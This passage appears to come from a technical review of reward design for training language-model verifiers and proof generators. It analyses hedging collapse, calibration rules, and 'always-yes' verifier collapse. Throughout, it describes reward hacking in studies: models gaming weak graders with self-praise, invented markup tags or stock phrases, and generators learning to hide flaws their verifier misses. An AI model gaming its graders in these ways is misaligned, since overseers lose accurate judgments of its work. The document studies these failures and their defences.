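One possible cause is that the reward is nearly flat when the verifier's belief p is close to one half. At p = 0.55, changing the verdict from 0.5 to 1 raises the expected reward by only 0.05. If the verifier gives 0.5 to every program, every verdict earns exactly 0.5, so there are no differences in reward for training to reinforce. This could keep a verifier near 0.5, but it doesn't explain how the verifier got there. The explanation also requires a fairly even mix of good and bad programs. If three quarters are good, an uninformed verifier earns an average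 of 0.75 by passing them all.

The model might have preferred middle scores from the start, but before this training it seems to have overused the top score when it judged programs one at a time. On one problem, it gave the top score to 12 of 16 programs, although only 4 of the 16 were correct. Other evidence suggests an early preference for middle scores. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), which concerns clinical scoring, cites several studies in which language models compressed their ratings toward the center of the scale. The prompt that Singh and colleagues used also defines a 5 out of 10 as "borderline," which encourages the model to give a 5 to any program it can't decide on.

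Training can turn this kind of overconfidence into hedging. On those 12 programs, a model receives on average at most a third of the reward for top scores, half for middle scores, and at least two thirds for bottom scores. A model that gradually lowers its scores from the top would therefore gain reward as it passes through the middle.

The model could also get stuck giving the middle score. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward doesn't change which verdicts training prefers. After the subtraction, a right verdict at either extreme earns 0.5, a wrong one loses 0.5, and a middle score earns 0, so the middle score works like declining to answer.

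*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards of this form, which are positive for right answers, negative for wrong ones and 0 for abstaining. It proves that a model can learn to abstain from nearly everything, including questions it could answer, under certain conditions, one of which is that answering every question would give a negative average reward. The model learns to abstain on the hard questions, and this carries over to the easy ones because the same parameters control both.

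They tested this on short factual questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For 500 questions that the model could answer reliably, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

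This seems the most plausible explanation for the safe bet collapse, although nobody has tested it. One gap is that a verifier that is wrong more than half the time could earn more reward by reversing its verdicts than by hedging, whereas the question-answering model didn't have that option.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is unlikely to be the cause of the hedging. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that this division pushes stated probabilities toward overconfidence, and so away from the middle. Singh and colleagues also trained without it.

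### Paying only for confident scores

Singh and colleagues fixed the collapse by rewarding the verifier only when its score is within 0.2 of the test result. A middle score now earns nothing, while choosing 0 or 1 at random still earns 0.5 on average. As long as the model occasionally outputs an extreme score, training will move it away from middle scores.

The fix also removes the reward for sincere doubt. Suppose a program has a 60 percent chance of passing:

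| Reward | Reporting 0.6 | Reporting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Plain distance, paid only within 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Squared error | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Plain distance already favors exaggeration by a small margin. With the threshold, a sincere 0.6 earns nothing whether the program passes or fails.

The lost information could matter later, when Singh and colleagues choose the best of many programs. They compare programs in pairs and give more weight to pairs with a large score gap, which they assume reflects confidence. If a verifier gives only extreme scores, the gap no longer indicates confidence. The threshold also doesn't prevent a verifier from giving every program the same extreme score. If three quarters of the programs pass, giving all of them the top score still yields an average reward of 0.75.

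Any reward with a flat region also risks drawing the model's confidence to the edge of that region. Che and colleagues observed this when they made a proper scoring rule constant below a chosen confidence, and the resulting decisions were no better at any setting they tried. They recommend training the stated confidence with a rule that has no flat region, rewarding correct answers separately, and applying a threshold only when the model is in use.

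Trained this way, their small model became confident enough to answer about 80 percent of questions, up from 47 percent, while accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. They read the confidence from the model's internal state, so their result may not carry over to scores that a model writes out. Still, a developer who wants firm verdicts could in principle train a verifier with squared error, then round its scores to pass or fail.

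On the three-mark proof scale, a tolerance of 0.2 requires an exact match. The generator in the earlier example would then receive 0.4 for reporting 0 or 1 and only 0.2 for reporting 0.5, so hedging is no longer the better choice. The tolerance must be below 0.5, because a middle score is within 0.5 of every possible outcome.

Exact match also gives no credit for near misses. In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language models that grade text on a numeric scale. They point out that exact match treats a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong when the right score is 5. When they trained a grader with this reward, the correlation between its scores and the reference scores collapsed. Their alternative averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, and penalizes the squared distance between that average and the reference score. The grader can then express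 doubt without committing to a middle score.

### Raising agreement to a power

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, faced a similar problem with open-ended questions, which have no answer key. Their method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation, trains a model to answer a question and predict how a judge will score the answer from 0 to 9 on five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. They feared that if the reward depended only on the distance between predicted and actual scores, the model could earn most of it by always predicting scores near the judge's mean.

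Their first remedy is to square the agreement, so that an average error of e points earns (1 − e/9)². They say this puts more pressure on large disagreements. A simple case shows what it does. Suppose the judge is equally likely to give a 1 or a 9, and the reward depends on a single score:

| Predicted score | Plain distance | Squared agreement | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
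| 5 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

Plain distance favors neither prediction, while squaring the agreement clearly favors the extreme one. So the remedy can discourage hedging, but it does this by punishing small errors more steeply, not large ones. The first point of error lowers the reward by 0.21 and the ninth by only 0.01, compared with 0.11 for every point under plain distance. A model that is unsure therefore gains by predicting one extreme.

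The same result follows algebraically, because the average of the squared agreement equals the square of the average agreement plus the variance of the agreement. Predicting 1 and predicting 5 have the same average agreement, but the riskier prediction earns an extra 0.20 from its variance. Squaring the error instead makes the middle score more attractive, as the last column shows.

In the proof example with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, squaring the agreement gives an expected reward of 0.45 for an extreme score and 0.40 for the middle one. Any power above about 1.6 would also make the middle score earn less than an extreme one in this example.

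The effect is probably much weaker in the actual training, because Zhang and colleagues average the error over the five qualities before squaring. Suppose the model predicts four of them exactly and the fifth is equally likely to be 1 or 9. Betting on 1 earns 0.838 on average and hedging with 5 earns 0.830, an advantage of less than 0.01 instead of 0.20. The full effect appears only if all five scores are high or low together. Zhang and colleagues never trained a model without the squaring, so there is no experimental evidence of how much it contributes.

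Raising agreement to a power also doesn't prevent hedging from earning a high reward when middle scores are common. If the judge gives 60 percent of answers a 5, 20 percent a 1 and 20 percent a 9, a model that always predicts 5 averages 0.72 under squared agreement, while one that always predicts 1 averages 0.39.

### Balancing the scores in training

Zhang and colleagues' second remedy deals with that imbalance. Between rounds of reinforcement learning, they train the model to reproduce the scores the judge gave the model's recent answers. Most of those scores were middling, so a random sample would teach the model little about very good or very bad answers. They therefore sort the answers into 25 groups, one for each combination of the five qualities and five score ranges (0–1, 2–3 and so on), and take one answer from each group in turn.

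Replacing this procedure with random sampling lowered measured agreement with the judge by 0.020 to 0.024 on three benchmarks and by 0.009 on a fourth. The full method's scores on these benchmarks ranged from 0.609 to 0.746. The effect is consistent but small, and each figure comes from a single training run. With balanced sampling, the trained model also predicted the judge about equally well across the range of scores, whereas the original model did worse at both ends.

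Balancing also teaches the model the wrong frequencies. Suppose 10 percent of answers get top scores and 60 percent get middle ones, but balanced training uses equal numbers of each. If an answer is actually four times as likely to get a middle score as a top one, the model would learn to assign a higher probability to the top score, by three to two.

Balancing could even encourage a proof generator to hedge. Suppose a developer showed the generator equal numbers of proofs scoring 0, 0.5 and 1, and rewarded it with 1 minus the distance between its reported score and the proof's score. A generator that couldn't judge its proofs would average 0.67 by always reporting 0.5, and 0.50 by always reporting 0 or always reporting 1. Balancing would therefore remove the advantage of always reporting 0 but favor always reporting 0.5. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by balancing only the stage in which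 the model copies the judge's exact scores, where a near miss gets no partial credit.

### What each rule makes a generator report

A generator that knows what score its proof will get does best by reporting it under every one of these rules. They differ only in what they reward when the generator is in doubt. The table compares four generators:

- The first knows the score.
- The second has the uncertain beliefs from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 for scores of 0, 0.5 and 1.
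- The third can't judge its proofs and knows only how often each score occurs: 60 percent of the time for 0, 10 percent for 0.5 and 30 percent for 1.
- The fourth faces a pass-or-fail outcome, believes that a pass has a 60 percent chance, and may report any number between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Knows the score | Uncertain | Uninformed | 60% sure of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | That score | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
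| Squared error | That score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Exact match | That score | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paid only within 0.2 | That score | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squared agreement | That score | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |

Squared error is the only rule that elicits the honest 60 percent and the only one that makes the uninformed generator hedge. It does both because the best report under squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes. The mean of a pass-or-fail outcome is its probability, but the mean of several proof scores may be a score that the proof is unlikely to get. In this example, the other rules avoid the uninformed hedge by making blanket confession the best report.

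### Hedging and honest uncertainty

When a verifier's score is the probability that a program will pass, 0.5 is an honest answer for a program that is as likely to pass as to fail, and the verifier should give it only to such programs. A proof score isn't a probability, so a single score can't express the belief that the three possible scores have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

A developer could let the generator report all three probabilities. The Brier score extends to this case by adding up the squared differences between each probability and the outcome (1 for the score the proof got, 0 for the other two). Reporting its true beliefs then gives the generator an average penalty of 0.64, compared with 1.20 for claiming certainty in either extreme score and 1.60 for claiming certainty in the middle score.

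In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of reward to train a model that searches for news and forecasts real events with several possible outcomes. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark. They also found that the training method can undo the benefit of a proper rule. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, in effect divides each outcome's probability by how much the rewards vary when that outcome occurs. If rewards varied twice as much after a 0 or a 1 as after a 0.5, beliefs of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 would become a target of one third each. Subtracting only the group's mean avoids this distortion.

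In their experiments, the division made the stated probabilities worse but barely changed how often the top-ranked outcome was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem. Their analysis assumes that all forecasts in a group concern the same event, so it would apply to a generator that assessed one proof many times, but not directly to a group of different proofs.

Common measures of calibration can't separate honest uncertainty from hedging either, and may give the hedger a better score. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) describe events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 has a measured calibration error that shrinks toward zero as the events accumulate. One who reports each true probability has an error of at least one third, because nearly every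 forecast is a different number and the measure compares each with a single outcome. They prove that replacing a set of forecasts with their average never increases the measured error under any calibration measure known before theirs.

Squared error does rank the two forecasters correctly, averaging about 0.241 for the truthful one and 0.250 for the constant one. Hartline and colleagues also built a calibration measure that truthful forecasts minimize. It splits the forecasts at a random cutoff, adds up the errors on each side, squares the two sums, and averages the result over all cutoffs.

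If a proof generator can give only three marks, a developer could also check for hedging by collecting the proofs it marked 0.5 and counting how many the verifier scored 0.5. If the generator gives 0.5 because it predicts minor errors, most of those proofs should score 0.5. If it is hedging on beliefs like those in the example, only about one in five will, and the rest will be split between scores of 0 and 1.

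## Self-critiques fitted to one verifier

A self-assessment reward rewards a generator for matching one particular verifier's judgments. The generator can earn it by getting better at judging proofs or by getting better at predicting that verifier, including its mistakes. When the verifier is right, both earn the same reward. A developer can tell them apart by comparing the generator's self-assessments with the judgments of a judge that wasn't used in training.

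The main experiment of this kind uses open-ended questions, and the others in this section use medical and scientific answers or short-answer mathematics. For full proofs, the evidence is the design of DeepSeekMath-V2 and what can be inferred from it.

### Predicting GPT-5.4

Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters and no instruction training. With Self-Evaluation Elicitation, the method from the previous section, they trained it to predict GPT-5.4's scores for its own answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 sees the answer without the predictions, so they can't sway it. The reward is

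> reward = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × agreement

Quality is the average of GPT-5.4's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, rescaled to between 0 and 1. It leaves out complexity and verbosity because a good answer needn't be complex or wordy. Agreement (with the squaring described in the previous section) covers all five attributes, because the model should still rate those two accurately. A response without readable scores gets −1.

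Training alternates for 15 cycles between ten steps of reinforcement learning on this reward and the stage in which the model copies GPT-5.4's actual scores for up to 400 of the resulting answers. In the copying stage, the loss (the error that training reduces) covers only the pieces of text that hold the scores, so the correction has no direct effect on how the model answers. When Zhang and colleagues applied the loss to the whole response, answer quality fell on all four of their benchmarks.

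The whole procedure uses 160 different prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a run on about 5,000 prompts that skipped the copying phase and used only the reward.

They then had two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, score the answers again. The table shows the agreement between the model's predictions and each judge's scores, before and after the full procedure, where 1 would be perfect:

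| Test questions | GPT-5.4 (training judge) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.632 → 0.731 | 0.585 → 0.670 | 0.651 → 0.709 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.702 → 0.746 | 0.609 → 0.704 | 0.650 → 0.690 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 0.517 → 0.609 | 0.443 → 0.551 | 0.522 → 0.612 |
| WildBench 2 | 0.504 → 0.609 | 0.430 → 0.564 | 0.524 → 0.620 |
| Average gain | 0.085 | 0.106 | 0.071 |

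The gain was about as large under the other two judges as under GPT-5.4, though it should have mostly disappeared if the model had learned only GPT-5.4's habits. The run with the reward alone is closer to how a proof generator trains, and its smaller gains also carried over, averaging 0.031 with GPT-5.4, 0.049 with Claude and 0.024 with Gemini.

There is a slight sign of fitting on HelpSteer2, the source of the training prompts, where the gain was largest when scored by the training judge. The sign is stronger for Llama-3-8B-Base, which went through the same procedure and gained 0.248 on HelpSteer2 when scored by GPT-5.4 but 0.157 when scored by Gemini. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and on the other three benchmarks Llama gained more when scored by Gemini than by GPT-5.4.

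Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has a transferable notion of quality, and that most of it was there before training. The second claim rests partly on the untrained model's agreement of 0.50 to 0.70, which is well above random guessing. But a model can beat random guessing without judging quality at all. If a judge's scores all lay two points from their average, a model that always predicted the average would reach an agreement of (1 − 2/9)², or about 0.60.

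A similar worry applies to the transfer. The untrained model is often overconfident, so if it learned only to write 5 where it used to write 8, it would move closer to all three judges without learning anything about which answers are good. On Arena-Hard, the judges give the untrained model average quality scores of about 5.1, 4.2 and 5.7 out of 9. In one published example of its overconfidence, a user asks why the browser window in Anki, a desktop flashcard program, keeps shutting down. The model's advice includes clearing cookies and disabling browser extensions, and it gives itself 8 for helpfulness and 8 for correctness, while GPT-5.4 gives it 2 for each.

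That can't be the whole explanation, because the trained model agreed with GPT-5.4 about equally well on good and bad answers, and a constant score of 5 would agree poorly on both. But measuring agreement by distance doesn't separate the two effects. A cleaner test would have the model score several answers to one prompt, then check whether a held-out judge ranks them in the same order. A proof generator needs this skill to pick the best of its drafts.

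The training also lasted only 150 steps of reinforcement learning. In the experiments described below, models typically began to exploit their judge after about 70 to several hundred steps, so a longer run might have transferred less well.

### Errors that judges share

Held-out judges can reveal quirks specific to GPT-5.4, but not a mistake that all three judges make. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results measure transfer between judges, not agreement with people.

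Language models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they were unrelated, so replacing a weak held-out judge with a strong one may make the judge less independent.

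Kim and colleagues also used individual models' answers as the key for grading other models. These judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer correct whenever they had made the same mistake. The effect was largest for models related to the judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that judges favor models similar to themselves and that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

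A different kind of grader may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges and decision models, a cheaper type of grader, agreed with each other more than with human labels. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters.

For proofs, the clearest sign of shared errors is that four commercial models all mislabeled the same 26 of 200 proofs in the experiment by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues. Even if each model had independently mislabeled 40 percent of the proofs, all four would have mislabeled only about five of the same ones.

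Judges still differ in some of their biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that response length biased three of four judges but not the fourth. A held-out judge can expose self-critiques fitted to such a bias, provided the held-out judge doesn't share it.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias by adding 0.5 to its score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the total. On instruction following, the model learned to praise itself and scored 23.7 on a strict test of that skill, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where an outside model compares answers in pairs, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues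 suspect that the outside judge also rewards such features. When they repeated the experiment on medical questions, the self-praising model did worse on both tests, so the outside judge does not always miss the problem.

### How a proof generator can echo its verifier

Several features of DeepSeekMath-V2's training make the generator's judgments resemble the verifier's for reasons unrelated to the proof. Shao and colleagues put the verifier's marking scheme into the generator's prompt. Both models write their critiques under the same instructions, which set the opening phrase and require a discussion of any doubtful steps, with an explanation of why each is or isn't correct. The generator can therefore learn which kinds of steps the verifier usually flags and how it usually judges them.

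The generator also starts each round with the verifier's weights, so it inherits the verifier's blind spots without having to learn them from the reward. The meta-verifier isn't independent either, because one trained model scores both proofs and critiques.

The automatic labeling in the last two rounds could make a blind spot permanent, because its labels go into the verifier's next training set. Repeated readings help catch a flaw that the verifier detects occasionally, but they produce a wrong label with high confidence if it never detects the flaw.

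How the meta-verifier treats an echo depends on which way the verifier was wrong. Take another argument for x + 1/x ≥ 2:

> The derivative of x + 1/x is 1 − 1/x², which is zero only at x = 1. The value there is 2, so 2 is the minimum.

The conclusion is true, but the argument never shows that x = 1 gives a minimum and not a maximum. Suppose a careful expert would give it 0.5 for the omission and the verifier gives it 1. Suppose also that the verifier gives 0.5 to some other proof, which is sound, because of an unfounded objection. Under DeepSeekMath-V2's formula, the possible self-assessments earn:

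| Verifier's mistake | Self-assessment | Meta-score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a real gap, gives 1 | Finds no flaws, predicts 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Misses a real gap, gives 1 | Names the gap, predicts 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Objects to a sound step, gives 0.5 | Finds no flaws, predicts 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Objects to a sound step, gives 0.5 | Repeats the objection, predicts 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Objects to a sound step, gives 0.5 | Repeats the objection, predicts 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |

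The meta-verifier catches an invented flaw (fourth row) unless it makes the same mistake as the verifier (last row). It does not catch missed flaws, because it counts a critique that names no flaws as reasonable. The generator therefore earns the full reward if it overlooks a flaw that the verifier also overlooks, and loses 0.12 if it points the flaw out.

A generator that has detected the gap can't predict with certainty whether the verifier will detect it too. If the verifier misses the gap with probability v and otherwise gives 0.5, predicting 1 earns more expected reward than naming the gap whenever v is above one half. Training therefore still rewards the generator for reporting flaws that the verifier usually finds, but teaches it to ignore those the verifier usually misses.

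*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of which errors graders usually miss. It classifies 53,447 cases in which a grader wrongly credited a medical or scientific answer with meeting a criterion. In about 35 percent, the grader treated something unstated as stated. In 36 percent, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In the rest, the match was too loose, such as accepting a related concept for the right one. The argument about the derivative belongs with the first group, because it omits a step that a reader who knows the function fills in without noticing.

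### When the grader's score is the only reward

The same study shows how far training can fit a model to its grader. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, and a grader marked each criterion as met or not. GPT-4o-mini served as a weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics but never supplied any reward.

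With GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then leveled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint and measured the share that all three panelists rejected. Over training, that share grew from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science, so by the end the model was mostly learning to satisfy the grader.

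With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. A better grader therefore seems mostly to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule out errors that the panel shares with both graders.

Even a perfectly applied rubric can be misleading. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panelists preferred the trained model's answers on 86 percent of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78 percent when they judged without it. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, and the trained model's answers had become longer, with more factual claims and more false ones. A proof verifier with a marking scheme directly checks whether the steps are correct,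 which should limit this problem, though it also checks for completeness.

With a weak enough judge, accuracy can collapse. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small models on grade-school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the right answer. The accuracy of a model the same size as the judge fell from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent. In a similar run with a smaller model, the judge's score rose while accuracy fell, and the model filled its output with brackets and invented markup tags that confused the judge.

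They then kept the same judge and changed the training. With a penalty for straying from the original model, a common safeguard, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 55.5 percent. Their own method, gradient regularization, reached 67.8 percent. It steers training away from places where a small change in the model produces a large change in reward, on the theory that a judge's rare errors create narrow peaks in the reward. They warn that the method may favor errors that are broad and flat. A gap in a proof that a verifier accepts in almost any wording would probably be an error of that kind.

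### Which loophole training finds first

A verifier can have many weaknesses that a generator never discovers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, set out to predict which ones it will. Some judges that compare short mathematical answers with an answer key accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as correct. Lyu and colleagues collected 14 such patterns and gave each an exposure score:

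> exposure = how often the model produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

The reasoning is simple. Training can reinforce a trick only after the model has stumbled on it and the judge has rewarded it.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against seven judges in 36 main runs, and in 12 of these the model learned to exploit a pattern. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate from the judge in only 6. They then did six more runs with pairs of patterns for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions, and the predictions from exposure, recorded beforehand, were correct in all six.

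The model almost never produced these patterns by itself (19 times in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues planted them in its earlier training data. Their experiment therefore shows which of several available patterns prevails, but it doesn't show that a model would come up with one unprompted.

For proofs, the product of the two factors favors ordinary gaps over bizarre tricks. Suppose a magic phrase fools the verifier 90 percent of the time, but the generator writes it only once in 10,000 proofs. Suppose 20 percent of proofs contain some ordinary gap, such as the unproved minimum, and the verifier misses it 10 percent of the time. The gap would then get past the verifier more than 200 times as often as the phrase. A generator that starts as a copy of its verifier should also tend to write the gaps its verifier misses, because it fails to detect them too. This is an extrapolation from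 short answers, but it suggests that the first loophole in a proof verifier will look like slightly careless mathematics.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where the rewarded trick is often the only success in its group. Under GRPO, if one proof in a group of 16 is wrongly accepted and the other 15 score 0, that proof gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as the single planted failure in the earlier example.

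How quickly a model finds a bias also depends on whether that bias accompanies good work. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each injected bias correlated with task performance early in training. The model found biases that correlated with good performance within about 70 to 120 steps, but took 478 steps to find self-praise on instruction following, which correlated with poor performance. Critique habits that usually accompany sound judgment, such as flagging every skipped step, might therefore be among the first that a generator exaggerates.

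### Changing the judge or the rubric

Researchers often use held-out judges to detect fitted behavior, as in the experiments above. Another measure is to use several verifiers in the reward itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists ensembles among the common defenses for learned reward models, which score answers without writing a critique. How much an ensemble would help with proofs depends on how many errors the verifiers share. Suppose a proof must pass three verifiers that each miss 30 percent of flawed proofs. If their misses are independent, only 2.7 percent of flawed proofs get through, but if they all miss the same ones, 30 percent do. Requiring all three to accept a proof also means rejecting more sound ones, which lowers the success rate and makes blanket confession more attractive.

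Developers could hide the marking scheme from the generator, which would remove one way for it to tailor its self-critiques to the verifier. But a generator with the verifier's weights has already learned the scheme, so starting it from a different model would probably help more. The experiments described here test neither change on proofs.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested varying the rubric by removing a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that a trick aimed at one criterion wouldn't be rewarded every time. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the results on new questions. For an 8-billion-parameter model, removing half the criteria raised the score Claude gave late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 on science questions and from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical ones. The science score still fell 16.4 points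 from its peak, compared with 21.5 when no criteria were removed.

DeepSeekMath-V2 marks proofs on a single overall scale, so a developer would have to split it into separate criteria, perhaps one for unproved claims and another for missing cases, before dropping any at random. Even then, dropping criteria wouldn't enable the verifier to detect a gap it always misses.

Blocking a known trick can delay the problem only briefly. When Lyu and colleagues added a rule to reject the pattern that had taken over a run, another pattern took over, only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that answers can earn high scores by asserting that they are correct or meet the rubric, and regraded them with instructions telling the judge not to reward such claims alone. For a proof generator, it is safer to hide the self-assessment from the verifier, as Shao and colleagues and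 Zhang and colleagues both do when they score the main answer. The verifier would still see any claim of rigor made inside the proof itself.

Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a warning signal that doesn't require a second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are under the model without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the grader's reward kept rising. In its present form, the signal wouldn't suit DeepSeekMath-V2's generator, which always has the marking scheme in its prompt.

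Human experts don't share a model's training, which makes them the most independent check available. Shao and colleagues already used them to label and grade proofs. A spot check for echoes should sample proofs that both the generator and the verifier scored 1, since a shared blind spot would lead both to accept a flawed proof. If 5 percent of those proofs contain a gap that both models miss, an expert who reads 59 of them at random has about a 95 percent chance of encountering at least one. For a gap that occurs in one proof in a thousand, the same chance would require about 3,000 readings.

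### Paying for flaws that lead to repairs

Another approach is to judge a critique by whether a model that acts on it produces a better answer, as it should if the named flaw is real. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a critique by how much a judge prefers the revised answer to the original. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards a critique both for judging the solution correctly and for leading to a successful revision, and reports gains on difficult mathematics benchmarks.

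A model may improve its second draft simply by trying again, so a better draft doesn't prove that the critique helped. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) tested this on multi-step agent tasks. Late in training on WebShop, a simulated online store, revising with a critique raised the reward by 7.54 points, while trying again without one raised it by 0.23. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) adds a stricter condition for writing tasks: the critique must name a real weakness, the writer must follow the advice, and the aspect it concerns must improve.

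Applied to proofs, this would expose vague admissions and invented flaws more reliably than reading the critique alone. But if the same verifier scores the repaired proof, naming a gap it misses earns no reward, because the original proof already scored 1 and the repair can't raise that. For the unproved minimum, adding the missing line wouldn't change the score. A held-out verifier, an expert or a Lean translation would have to score both versions for the repair to count.

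A repair reward would also strongly reward planted flaws. A generator that deliberately wrote "every positive number is at least 2" can identify the mistake exactly and fix it in one line, while one that made a subtle error in a long proof may be unable to fix it at all. A developer would need to reward the quality of the first draft enough to outweigh this, as DeepSeekMath-V2's weight of 0.76 does for the simpler kind of deliberate failure.

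## Soft-SVeRL: when the verifier learns to say yes

In most of the schemes described so far, the verifier stays fixed while the generator learns to match it. If one model does both jobs, the two scores can also come to match because the verifier changes. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, May 2026), a paper from the AI company Cohere, describes how such a verifier can drift toward approving everything. Its evidence comes from instruction following, not proofs, and its training method rewards the model for high scores, with no separate reward for agreement.

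### Two ways to raise the same reward

In a typical task, the model must write exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". Another model turns the request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and the verifier answers each question about the response. The reward grows with the share of items passed, so a response that uses "travel" but meets every other requirement still earns partial credit. Soft-SVeRL uses the same weights to write the response and answer the checklist. This avoids running a separate verifier, and it works even when no stronger model is available to judge the response.

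The danger is that the verifier answers yes to almost every question about every response. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse and give two causes.

The generator and the verifier share biases. A model is most likely to overrate the responses it produces most easily. A verifier can therefore do well on a fixed test set and still be unreliable on what the current generator writes. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a language model checking its own answers to a set of olympiad-level problems flagged only 9 to 13 percent of the wrong ones.

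The other cause is the training objective. A generator with a separate verifier can raise its reward only by writing responses that the verifier scores more highly, but when the two share weights, training can also raise the reward by making the verifier more lenient. Suppose 30 of 100 responses pass. Fixing ten of the bad responses would raise the pass rate to 40 percent, and so would approving ten of them unchanged. Both changes raise the objective equally, and leniency is probably easier to learn.

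### What happened without protection

Dash and colleagues started from Command R7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as length limits and required keywords. The model's score fell from 73.9 percent before training to 55.1 percent after 400 steps of training on its own verdicts.

The paper describes the reward as improving while accuracy fell, and calls this consistent with always-yes collapse. It doesn't report how often the verifier answered yes during the run, so the collapse is an inference from the falling accuracy.

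Another run helps separate the two causes by using the initial model as a fixed verifier, which shared the generator's initial biases but couldn't become more lenient. After 200 steps, the generator scored 73.8 percent, almost exactly its starting score. With a separate 20-billion-parameter verifier, it reached 82.4 percent in 200 steps. Shared biases may therefore be enough to prevent improvement, while the large drop seems to require a verifier that changes. The comparison with the large drop is loose because the run that produced it differed in length.

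### The stabilizers

Dash and colleagues steady the reward by having the verifier answer each checklist question three or eight times. An item passes if at least 75 percent of the votes are yes, which means all three or at least six of eight.

Soft-SVeRL also trains the shared model to judge correctly, using "gold" responses with known labels for each checklist item. It adds recent responses from the generator, labeled by the verifier's own votes. An item with at least 75 percent yes votes counts as satisfied, one with at most 37.5 percent counts as unsatisfied, and the rest are discarded. The recent responses show the verifier the mistakes the generator currently makes, but only the gold examples bring in information from outside the model. If the verifier already approves a certain mistake every time, its votes will label that mistake as correct.

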